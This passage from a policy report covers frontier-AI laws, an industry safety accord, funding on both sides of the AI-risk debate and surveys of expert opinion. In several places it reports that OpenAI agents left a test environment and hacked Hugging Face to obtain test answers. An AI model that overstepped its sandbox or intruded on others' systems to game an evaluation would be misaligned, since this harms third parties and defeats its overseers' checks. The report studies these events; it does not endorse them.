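New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter bill than SB 53 and ended up close to it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has yielded no reports yet. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them 72 hours rather than 15 days to report an incident. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator and sets maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeat violations. New York and Illinois, in the latter's SB 315, both use California's definition of a critical safety incident, so Arnold and Llerena's doubts about whether the Hugging Face hack qualified apply in all three states.

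The EU asks for more. Its AI Act binds developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives them a way to show that they comply. The code's safety chapter applies to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers who sign this chapter must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a detailed report on each model, usually with an assessment by independent evaluators. They must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, and serious cybersecurity breaches within five. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

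Most of this information goes to officials in private. Senator Wiener's office contrasts this with California's SB 53, whose disclosures are less detailed but public. When scientists disagree, European officials may know a great deal about an incident but must judge it with the few experts who have access. Outsiders would have no way of knowing, for example, whether Hugging Face's breach led to a confidential report in Brussels. Under SB 53, LeCun and Bengio can read the same document and argue about it in public, but it may leave out what they need to know.

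### Washington: an accord and attempts to override the states

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House. The agreement is titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and the companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check that the controls work, and form a committee of its directors to evaluate the auditors' findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

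On paper, the companies accepted the outside audits that California had left out of SB 53. But they can withdraw without a penalty, and the auditors answer to the companies' own directors. Scribner, Mills and Curi's *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that he planned a board of about ten people to oversee it. The accord leaves open whether Congress should eventually turn its steps into law, and gives no date or condition.

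Trump's reasons for signing seem to have had little to do with the split among experts. Izaguirre reports in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) that Trump has dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax". Rugaber and colleagues describe the meeting as a response to public anxiety, and it took place amid local opposition to data centres. Trump may therefore have wanted to reassure voters that someone was checking, even if he thought the danger was imaginary.

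Federal politicians have also tried to stop states from making their own AI rules. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an order can't itself repeal a state law. In October 2026 the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* still treated the three states' laws as the main American rules for frontier models, and Izaguirre described Congress as inactive.

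Under SB 53, California can let companies follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of its own if the federal rules are at least as strict. The risk for states is a weaker federal rule that also bars them from setting stronger ones. The working group cited tobacco as a precedent, because weaker federal regulation overrode several states' efforts to respond to the harm.

### Triggers for stronger rules

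Requiring evidence is a hedge only if the evidence can change what a government does. None of the American measures commits a government to adopt stricter rules if a specified event occurs.

| Measure | Who sees the evidence | What could lead to stronger rules | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The public sees frameworks and model reports; a state office sees incident reports | A yearly review of which models and companies the law covers | California's legislature and governor |
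| RAISE Act | The public and a new state office | The office's yearly reports | New York's legislature and governor |
| EU AI Act and code | The AI Office, with some public summaries | An alert from a scientific panel, or the Commission's own findings | The European Commission |
| September 2026 accord | Company directors | None specified | Congress, if it chose to |

The EU comes closest to assigning both the job of raising the alarm and the power to act on it. Its panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model that may pose systemic risk, even if the model falls below the computing threshold. The Commission can then impose the stricter duties, and it can also restrict a model's access to the European market. A panel split between members who agree with LeCun and members who agree with Hinton might struggle to agree on an alert, but they would at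 least be debating the risks of a particular model.

California law requires stronger precautions only when a company's own framework calls for them. Each large developer decides which abilities make a model dangerous and what it will do when a model has them, and the law then requires it to follow through. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some internal work on a model called Astra after concluding that the model had reached the company's "critical" level for cyberattacks. But a developer can rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. KQED reported after the hack that the Future of Life Institute had warned that many companies were quietly retreating from their safety commitments.

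A state could have written its own trigger. In 2025, for example, it could have decided to require independent audits if any company's AI left its test environment and broke into someone else's computers. People who doubted that this would ever happen could have agreed without giving anything up. Instead, after it did happen, Wiener and legislators from New York and Illinois had to ask the companies to make a safety pact among themselves, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports.

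Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats". California's Department of Technology must deliver its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, but the law requires it to consider only whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large developer. The department would have to go beyond its instructions to recommend compulsory audits or a wider definition of an incident, even if it concluded from the summer's incidents that California needed them.

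## The claim that the disagreement is amplified by those who profit from it

People on each side of the split accuse the other side's backers of exaggerating it. Critics of the AI industry say that companies and investors promote doubt about catastrophic risk to avoid regulation, as tobacco companies did about cancer and oil companies did about climate change. Critics of the warnings say that AI laboratories and wealthy donors promote fear because it brings them attention, research money or rules that shut out competitors. Both accusations could be true, and neither would show who is right about the danger. But promoting doubt or fear in these ways could leave officials thinking that scientists are more divided than they are.

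### The tobacco precedent

The comparison with tobacco comes mostly from a 2010 book by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. A summary of the book, also titled *Merchants of Doubt* (Teagarden, 2018), quotes a 1969 memo in which a tobacco executive wrote, "Doubt is our product." The industry recruited Frederick Seitz, a physicist who had led the US National Academy of Sciences. He knew almost nothing about the research on smoking, but people outside science trusted him because he was eminent.

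*From nuclear winter to climate change* (Oreskes, 2015) describes how Seitz and two other physicists founded a think tank in 1984 to defend President Reagan's missile-defence programme. They told journalists that scientists were divided and that dissenters therefore deserved equal time, and they later used the same approach against climate research. Oreskes thinks their main motive was political, because they saw environmental regulation as a step towards socialism.

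This history suggests four questions to ask when someone disputes a danger. Are they experts on it? Who pays them? Do they respond to new evidence? And are scientists as divided in the research literature as they seem in the press? Oreskes answered the last question for climate change by examining 928 papers, a tenth of the peer-reviewed work on the subject over ten years according to Hewitt (2012) in *Do You Accept the Science of Climate Change?*. She found no significant disagreement that people were warming the planet. The press gave a different impression. In a passage quoted in NCSE's *A preview of Merchants of Doubt*, Oreskes and Conway argue that this made it easier for the American government to do nothing.

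The questions fit AI imperfectly because Oreskes and Conway studied people who attacked a scientific consensus. Scientists have no consensus about extinction from AI, so nobody can say whether Hinton or LeCun is the dissenter, and both camps have to answer the questions.

To support the comparison, Casper and colleagues print three unlabelled quotations and ask readers to guess who said what. One is from a cancer doctor who testified about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from the letter that Lofgren and other members of Congress sent Newsom about SB 1047. The quotations are hard to tell apart, but a request for more evidence sounds much the same whether or not the evidence already exists. Researchers had a great deal of evidence about smoking by 1965, whereas in 2024 they had little about mass casualties from AI models.

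### Expertise and the research literature

Unlike Seitz, LeCun is talking about his own field, as are Hinton and Bengio. All three understand how neural networks learn as well as anyone alive. That doesn't make them experts on biological weapons or on how governments behave in a crisis, but both camps make claims about these subjects.

Many of the people who understand frontier models best build them for a living, whereas doctors with no ties to cigarette companies could measure what smoking did to people. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference, according to Casper and colleagues. They also cite research showing that a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point worked for a big technology company or taken its money. The literature is therefore a less independent check on the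 press than it was for climate change. The bias could go in either direction, because a company may like research that makes its product look harmless or powerful.

Sceptics seem to have made their case more in the press than in journals. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical study, notes that critics of the extinction warnings write in blog posts, opinion pieces and social media, and it takes the arguments it assesses from popular media. But LeCun's technical claims about planning draw on published research, and the worried camp also relies heavily on open letters, interviews and a popular book.

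AI scientists also disagree when no journalists are involved. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts' estimates of the risk of extinction were still far apart after months of discussion. Oreskes found no comparable spread among climate scientists on whether people were causing warming.

### Who pays

Both camps have financial backing. Some of the clearest figures concern super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The super PAC figures in the table come from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) and Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). The figure for the foundation Open Philanthropy comes from AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based group that studies automated decision-making.

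| Who paid | Amount | Recipient | Recipient's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, investors | $50 million by March 2026 | Leading the Future, a super PAC | Wants light regulation |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman | $25 million by March 2026 | Leading the Future | Wants light regulation |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | $1 million | Public First, a rival super PAC network | Wants tighter regulation |
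| Open Philanthropy | $336 million | Research on AI safety | Treats loss of control as a serious problem |
| Canadian and German governments | CAN$300 million | LawZero | Its founder, Bengio, warns of loss of control |
| Investors | More than $1 billion | AMI Labs | Its chairman, LeCun, calls an AI takeover science fiction |
| AMD | $8.2 billion | World Labs, which it bought | Its founder, Li, opposed SB 1047 |

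Adding up these sums for each side would mean little because they pay for very different things. A research grant funds years of work, while an investor in AMI Labs wants a return regardless of LeCun's views on extinction. Hinton, an emeritus professor, runs no comparable organisation, though professors can also own shares or charge for speeches.

Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future started in August 2025 with a plan to spend $100 million supporting politicians friendly to AI. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave $75 million of the $75.5 million it had raised by the end of March. Public First's funding is harder to trace. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that the money not go to elections. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unsigned tracker, puts Anthropic's contribution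 at $20 million and adds that the non-profit received $30 million from undisclosed sources.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing a single candidate for Congress, Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state legislature. The networks cut back as voters grew angrier about data centres and jobs, and Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November.

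Companies also lobby officials directly:

- In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying, nearly three times as much as before, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million. These are Financial Times figures that the Norwegian site digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* reports.
- In the third quarter Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company, as Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, found.
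- OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in that quarter, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

Anthropic's gifts have supported AI regulation, so a campaigner for regulation was wrong to tell POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". However, Leading the Future's declared donors have given far more to election campaigns than Amodei has. The lobbying totals don't show whether lobbyists mentioned extinction or what they said about it. Companies also lobby about data centres and many other things.

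Funders can make a camp bigger without changing anyone's mind. A foundation that worries about loss of control will tend to support researchers who share the worry, and those researchers will publish more and train students. A company will tend to promote scientists who think its products are safe. An essay in the magazine Noema, quoted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, attributes the spread of talk about superintelligence to a "well-resourced movement" rather than to agreement among experts. That may be partly true, but money can spread true ideas as well as false ones, and Hinton and Bengio were famous long before they issued warnings.

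Undisclosed interests are a more specific problem. The five authors whom Casper and colleagues criticised for hiding their ties to industry included a vice president of AI research at Meta and founders of several AI companies. The article's publishers later added a note that some authors had other affiliations, but didn't name them. *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, the open letter to Newsom, lists Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia only as Berkeley professors, although both co-founded the software company Databricks. They may have just filled in one job title on a form. Three signatories from the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz did include the firm's name.

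### What Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener

Andreessen Horowitz's dispute with Scott Wiener over SB 1047 is a good place to look for the tobacco strategy. In July 2024 Wiener accused the firm of misrepresenting the bill. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, replied in a letter on 2 August (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). He stated the firm's interest openly, writing that it had more than $35 billion in committed capital and stakes in nearly 100 AI companies.

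The letter is mostly about law and cost. Ramaswamy argued that the bill would unconstitutionally burden interstate trade and that the law already punished people who make biological weapons or hack infrastructure. He objected to making developers certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury, because their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger and the certificates would reveal little. He also warned that hackers could exploit a compulsory shutdown mechanism, and that auditors had no agreed standards to apply.

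The point about padded certificates is plausible, and Lofgren also raised the lack of standards. But criminal law punishes a person after an attack, while Wiener wanted developers to prevent one. Ramaswamy's evidence that start-ups routinely spend over $100 million on training was that several had raised that much from investors, which doesn't show they spent it on training. He also counted three existing models above a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, but companies had trained those models from scratch, and the threshold applied to the computing power used to fine-tune a model the bill already covered.

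In the letter, Ramaswamy said the bill's benefits were "essentially nil" because other laws already covered the harms. He did not claim that scientists disagree about catastrophe or that catastrophe is unlikely. The letter is therefore a poor example of the tobacco industry's method, which was to dispute that the harm existed, and it reads like an ordinary business objection to an expensive law.

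The firm's partners did attack the science elsewhere. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks opposing arguments about AI risk into their premises, reconstructs Andreessen's case. He holds that extinction claims are closer to religion than science because nobody can test them. He also thinks they are contradictory, because they require an AI clever enough to destroy the world but stupid enough to follow a rule blindly. The objection about testing has some merit, since nobody can safely run the decisive experiment. The charge of contradiction is weaker, because a very capable AI can still pursue a narrow goal, as the OpenAI agents did when they hacked Hugging Face only to get the answers to a test.

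Martin Casado, another partner, comes closest to the tobacco executives. Casper and colleagues quote him arguing in 2024 that governments shouldn't create new rules until people understand how much risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. He didn't say in that passage when that would be. Meanwhile, his firm was opposing a bill that would have required test records and audits, which might have supplied some of the evidence. Ramaswamy would presumably reply that the bill would have produced paperwork rather than evidence.

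### Alarm as a business strategy

Several signatories of the veto letter thought SB 1047's supporters were the ones who stood to gain, and accused them of regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. Shivani Mitra of the AI company Nous Research called the bill "an attempt at regulatory capture by powerful monopolies". Ramaswamy said such rules could favour large companies because they have "armies of lawyers", while start-ups must pay for outside advice.

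The large laboratories didn't act as if they wanted the bill for that purpose. OpenAI opposed it, and Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened it. SB 53 puts its strictest duties on the largest developers, so it spares the small rivals that a cartel would want to burden. A subtler kind of capture remains possible, because a company that sells access to a closed model would gain from limits on free, open ones, whether or not it believes AI could cause human extinction.

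*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) makes nearly the opposite accusation, that executives talk about extinction to avoid regulation. Tobacco companies asked for more evidence about present harm, but Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies distract politicians from present harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, by describing future ones. He points out that executives who signed the March 2023 letter asking for a pause didn't pause. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in a speech and moments later praised the industry's voluntary rules. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, similarly argues that talk of AGI gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands".

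An executive can want every company to stop and still refuse to stop alone, so asking for a pause while continuing to build isn't proof of insincerity, though it looks insincere. If executives talked about catastrophic risks to avoid rules, they partly failed, since the EU and three American states now regulate frontier models, partly because of those risks. Kayser-Bril, who doesn't claim to have found a plan, thinks it more likely that executives noticed the story was working and kept telling it.

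Both versions of the claim explain the behavior of companies better than that of the scientists. Hinton had left the industry before he became its best-known critic. Bengio has told safety researchers to leave the leading laboratories, which he would be unlikely to do if he were trying to promote them.

### Did the scientists' views change with their jobs?

If employers determine what scientists say about AI, scientists should change position when they change employer. Hinton left Google in 2023, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reports that he attributed his departure to concern about the damage AI could do. His views therefore changed before his job did, which counts against the idea that a new source of income shaped them. His case doesn't show how freely he would have spoken if he had stayed.

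LeCun's views didn't visibly change when he left Meta to start AMI Labs. In 2023, while at Meta, he thought it was too early to worry about AI safety, and in 2026 he was still unworried. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, had similar doubts and was sceptical of speculative and futuristic predictions. If LeCun had been repeating Meta's line against his own judgement, he could have dropped it after leaving. However, AMI Labs is also an AI company and needs investors, so the comparison can't separate his convictions from his interests. A move to a job with no stake in AI would be more informative.

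All three Turing winners have also adjusted their views in response to evidence. Hinton has shortened his timetable, and LeCun now makes an exception for mathematics and software when he says that AI only reproduces existing knowledge. Oreskes describes commentators who blamed the American ban on the pesticide DDT for malaria deaths in Africa, where the ban never applied, and none of the three is doing anything like that. Hinton and Bengio have moved towards optimism as well as alarm. Hinton said in 2025 that he had become somewhat more optimistic, citing his idea of giving AI "maternal instincts". Bengio told Fortune in January 2026 that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because of his work at LawZero. LeCun has changed his views less, and has interpreted the summer's incidents as consistent with his earlier conclusion.

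Money may be the wrong motive to look for. Bengio has admitted that he played down the danger for years because he loved his work, and no financial disclosure would have revealed that.

### Amplified or invented

Nobody appears to have invented the disagreement. Leading experts are on both sides, kept their positions when they changed jobs, and disagreed in public more than two years before Leading the Future existed. On second-hand smoke, by contrast, Oreskes found no dissent on the expert panel that concluded it causes cancer.

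There is better evidence of amplification, though its scale is unknown. Funders support people who already agree with them, some authors have not disclosed their business interests, and politicians have helped scientists publish, as Wiener's office did with Bengio's reply to Li. Measuring the effect would require comparing how often each view appears in the press with how many researchers hold it. Campaign and lobbying reports show only that interested parties spend heavily to influence regulation, which would be true even if the scientists agreed.

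Companies can also prolong the disagreement without paying any scientist, by withholding evidence that might narrow it. Because OpenAI limited its outside investigators, for example, LeCun and Bengio can keep explaining the same incident in incompatible ways.

Oreskes and Conway could show intent because they had the tobacco industry's own documents. Kayser-Bril cites no equivalent of the 1969 memo from an AI company, and Casper and colleagues rely on similar wording and missing disclosures. Such documents may exist and may come out in a lawsuit. Until then, a legislature can at least require every scientist who testifies to list employers, shares and grants, which would cost almost nothing and apply equally to both camps.

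## What surveys and structured debates show about why experts disagree

Several teams have surveyed large numbers of AI researchers since 2023. These surveys help show whether money and publicity exaggerate the split, because researchers answer them without a journalist asking. Most respondents treat serious harm from AI as a real concern, but they disagree enormously about the chance of extinction, so the split is real. The results also depend heavily on how the question is worded and who answers it.

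### How far apart researchers are

The most quoted figures are three years old and come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues for AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. They surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. In one version of a question, 1,321 of these people estimated how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

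The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high figures. Hinton's usual estimate of 10% to 20% and LeCun's of near zero both fall well within the range of responses. An official who hears only from these two won't learn that many researchers put the risk at a few per cent.

Other surveys also suggest that the field doesn't divide neatly into two camps. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41% expected both high risks and high benefits, twice the share who were simply positive. In another survey, 76% of 475 members of the field's main American association thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. LeCun's doubts about today's methods therefore had plenty of support, although some members may have changed their minds since.

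An expert can agree with LeCun about the methods and still worry about the risks. Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Of these, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The shares total 121%, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements.

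The newest estimates come from LEAP, a panel of more than 300 AI experts and 60 superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events (Forecasting Research Institute). The panel answered the questions in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* in May and June 2026, shortly before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Their median estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10% if by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

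The same people answered for both scenarios, so the fivefold difference reflects how much they think the speed of progress matters. LeCun expects gradual progress and Hinton expects fast progress, which could explain part of their disagreement. Different views about speed can't explain most of the far larger gap between Hinton and Ng.

Experts and superforecasters disagree much less about smaller AI disasters than about extinction. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the risk of extinction about eight times higher than superforecasters did. In LEAP, experts gave a 62% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and the superforecasters gave 70%. Forecasters can think a smaller AI disaster is likely and still doubt that AI will kill everyone.

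### Why a top worry is different from a probability

In April 2026 *Nature* reported that only 3% of AI scientists rank extinction as their top worry. The figure comes from O'Donovan's team at University College London, who asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories, and 3.4% of the answers fell under existential risk.

That result is compatible with a median estimate of 5%. A researcher might see a 5% chance that AI will destroy humanity, be almost certain that it will fill elections with fake videos, and honestly name the videos as her top worry. Because the question allows only one answer, it doesn't record her other concerns. Asking for the probability of extinction, by contrast, makes everyone consider it, including people who would never have brought it up.

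The 3% is also more substantial than it looks, because every worry had a low share. Malicious use ranked first at 10.6%, while bias had 4.5% and privacy 4.0%. The 4.0% for privacy does not mean that the other 96% of AI researchers are unconcerned about it.

The apparent level of concern about existential risk also depends on how answers were categorised. O'Donovan and colleagues counted worries about "alignment and control" (4.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Since an answer could carry up to three labels, the three categories together cover at most 8.4% of answers, which would rank them fourth, just behind misinformation. Separating the categories understates concern about extinction, but merging them would overstate it, because some answers about control concerned milder problems. The researcher who did most of the sorting acknowledged in Responsible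 AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

The survey is still good evidence that extinction isn't the first thing most AI researchers think of, which one wouldn't guess from the open letters. But respondents answered in June and July 2024, nearly two years before *Nature* reported the figure, so it can't reflect the incidents of summer 2026.

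Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked one panel both kinds of question. In their Delphi study in late 2025, 272 experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth of 24 risks when the experts chose their top three concerns, but 20th when they rated severity. The wording of the questions may not explain all of that difference, because everyone chose concerns from the full list but rated severity only for risks in their own specialty.

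The definition of a catastrophe can change the result even more. For Saeri's team it meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is roughly the damage from a very bad hurricane. On average, their experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause one by 2030. Earlier forecasting tournaments, one of which set the threshold at about 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for the same date. A minister could hear either result described as the experts' estimate of "catastrophic risk".

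| Who answered | What they were estimating or choosing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no deadline | Median 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 (O’Donovan and colleagues) | The one thing that worries them most | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Experts on particular AI risks, 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | Chance that dangerous capabilities cause, for example, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
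| AI experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Chance that AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid progress) |
| The same experts, 2026 | Chance of an AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | Median 62% |

Even professional forecasters can misread their own questions. After publishing *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its description of a 23% figure. It had presented the figure as a probability, but the panellists had been predicting what other panellists would say.

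### Who answers and who counts as an expert

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said many of them were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine better than people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming headline. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

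Katja Grace, who led the survey, defends it in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). Her team asked about extinction or similar outcomes in four ways, and every version produced a median of 5% or 10%. Small changes of wording therefore made little difference, but this doesn't fully answer Dietterich, since every version prompted respondents to think about extinction.

Critics also suspect that people who fear extinction were more eager to respond, and that funders who share the fear influenced the questions. Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, which is strong evidence that campaigners didn't produce the result. But it also means many answers were quick guesses from people who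 had hardly considered the question, so the 5% deserves little weight as a forecast.

About 15% of the people whom AI Impacts contacted took part. Some of the others may have stayed away because they disliked the subject. Grace considers shares of up to a tenth. If a tenth did so and would all have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents resemble those who answered, the true median would be roughly the 45th percentile of the answers. Grace says that figure is 5%, the same as the reported median, so a boycott of that size would barely change the result. But nobody knows whether the other non-respondents, about three quarters of everyone invited, resemble the people who answered.

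The London survey has the same problem more severely. O'Donovan's team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. AI Impacts puts it at 4%, which matches the 4,260 usable responses from 99,516 invitations. Field heard back from 10% of the 1,090 people he emailed, and most of the safety researchers in his sample came from a fellowship he belonged to.

These teams also defined "expert" differently. AI Impacts invited authors from six leading technical venues. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected that this left out the main AI ethics conferences, whose authors might have emphasised other harms. O'Donovan's team invited authors of papers in an online archive, including social scientists and people who merely apply AI in other fields. Few people in either group are experts on pandemics or on how governments behave in a crisis,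 and the same is true of the Turing winners.

An extreme example shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a public Harvard event answered a version of AI Impacts' question beforehand. Their mean answer was 50.5%, three times the researchers' figure. People who attend an event on AI risk are likely to be worried about it already. Some of the gap may also arise because the audience chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years after the researchers.

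An official who asks a chatbot instead may not learn that experts disagree. Kauk put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models in November 2026. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including earlier surveys, and warns that they may convey a consensus that doesn't exist.

### Whether sceptics just don't know the arguments

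Field found that people who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that we can always switch them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and to want more caution. These are only tendencies. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, which is low enough that many people could hold mixed views.

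The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with the ideas of AI safety research. One of these ideas is instrumental convergence, the technical name for Bengio's point that staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal. Field writes in his summary that only 21% of the experts had heard of it, but his detailed results imply that 37% knew at least a little about it. By either figure, most of the experts knew almost nothing about one of the main arguments for loss of control.

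Field concludes that advocates of AI safety should begin by explaining their basic concepts. That would help if ignorance causes scepticism. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety, which would also explain why sceptics know less about it. A survey taken at one moment can't separate the two explanations. A better test is to teach sceptics the arguments and see whether they change their minds.

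### Eight weeks of debate

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran something close to that test for the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2023, and reported it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two specialists in relevant fields). The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of this group.

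The format was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Participants argued in an online forum and met one-to-one every two weeks in video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition excludes a future in which AI permanently rules over billions of people, which would count as existential risk in Bengio's sense and in AI Impacts' question.

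| | Starting median | Final median | Final range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the small changes in estimates had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4.

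Rosenberg's team tested four explanations for the disagreement. The first was that the two sides hadn't engaged properly or didn't understand each other. The evidence was moderately against this, since each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other side used. That also counts against ignorance of the arguments as the main cause of scepticism, at least among superforecasters. AI researchers who have never encountered the arguments might react differently.

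A second possible explanation was that the two sides expected different things to happen by 2030. They did disagree about many near-term events, but learning the outcome of any one of them would not have brought the two sides much closer. Learning the answer to the best question they found would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, on average.

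Different expectations about the long term explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 (the median probabilities were 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned group). But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics expected this in 2450. When the question covered the next thousand years and included the death of half the population or widespread misery, the concerned group's estimate was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Much of the dispute is therefore about when a catastrophe could happen and how hard it would be to kill everyone.

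The difficulty of killing everyone explains only part of the disagreement. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median concerned participant gave a 32% chance.

The researchers also found signs of the last explanation, that the groups see the world differently. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group reasoned from the history of species, in which the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out others. Evidence about a particular AI model may do little to change either outlook.

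The collaboration is a limited guide to the public disagreement. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the result can't show how divided the field is. Most of the sceptics weren't AI scientists, and the discussion might have gone differently if it had included LeCun's technical objections. Several sceptics also considered their own estimates alarming, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

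### What could change their minds

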